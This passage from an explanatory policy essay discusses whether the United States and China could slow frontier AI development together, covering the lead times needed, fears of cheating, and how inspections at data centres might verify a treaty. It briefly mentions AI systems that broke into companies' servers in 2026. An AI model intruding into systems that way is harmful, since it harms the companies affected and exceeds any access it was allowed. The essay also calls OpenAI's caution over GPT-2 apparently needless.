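How much a country can slow down this way depends on how far ahead it is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, so either export controls must lengthen the lead considerably or China must slow down too.

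Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. Nobody expects a lead over China to last that long, so on his view an agreement with China is essential. On Amodei's view, an agreement would be valuable, but the United States could do some good without one. Even if the two countries reached an agreement, Scher and colleagues think a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years without global enforcement.

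Many American politicians doubt that China would keep its word. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, called the country "our foremost enemy" when he welcomed the November chip rule, and wants to protect America's lead. Bessent, who supports the dialogue, also considers that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Soviet Union did break the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, but that treaty had no inspectors, and a frontier data centre is much easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. Fear of cheating is a good reason to reject an unverified promise, but a weaker one when a treaty includes inspections. Chinese officials can also point out that the United States withdrew from its nuclear agreement with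 Iran.

Others think the danger is exaggerated. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), and in September he was reluctant to add safeguards that might make the United States lose its lead. People who share this view can point to OpenAI's apparently needless caution over GPT-2. If they are right, a long halt would needlessly delay medicines and other benefits. But GPT-2 could barely write a convincing news story, and the systems that broke into real companies' servers in 2026 are better evidence about today's risks. Exaggerated danger would also be a much stronger reason to reject a halt lasting decades than to reject a hotline or shared testing methods.

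China's official position is more favourable to coordination than Trump's. Xi has appealed for human control of AI, and the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Experts at Fudan University's AI governance centre also sounded fairly optimistic after the May summit. They wrote that the long-term prospects for cooperation "remain promising", and that the summit had helped to make the two countries' talks on AI more practical (Fudan University, 2026).

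None of these Chinese statements includes an offer to limit the training of Chinese models. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the leader, and it can praise cooperation without committing to anything. China might also reject a rule that slowed everyone equally, because the rule would keep it behind permanently, much as the Baruch Plan would have done to the Soviet Union. The draft treaty is fairer in this respect because its single limit is well below what both countries have already trained, but American leaders would find it hard to accept for the same reason.

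The American and Chinese governments could test whether verification works before they agree on any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to test whether their instruments could verify compliance with a treaty that neither country had yet ratified. The United States ratified it two years later. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar test at one data centre in each country, using old chips and a model that both sides had already published, so that a failure would expose very little.
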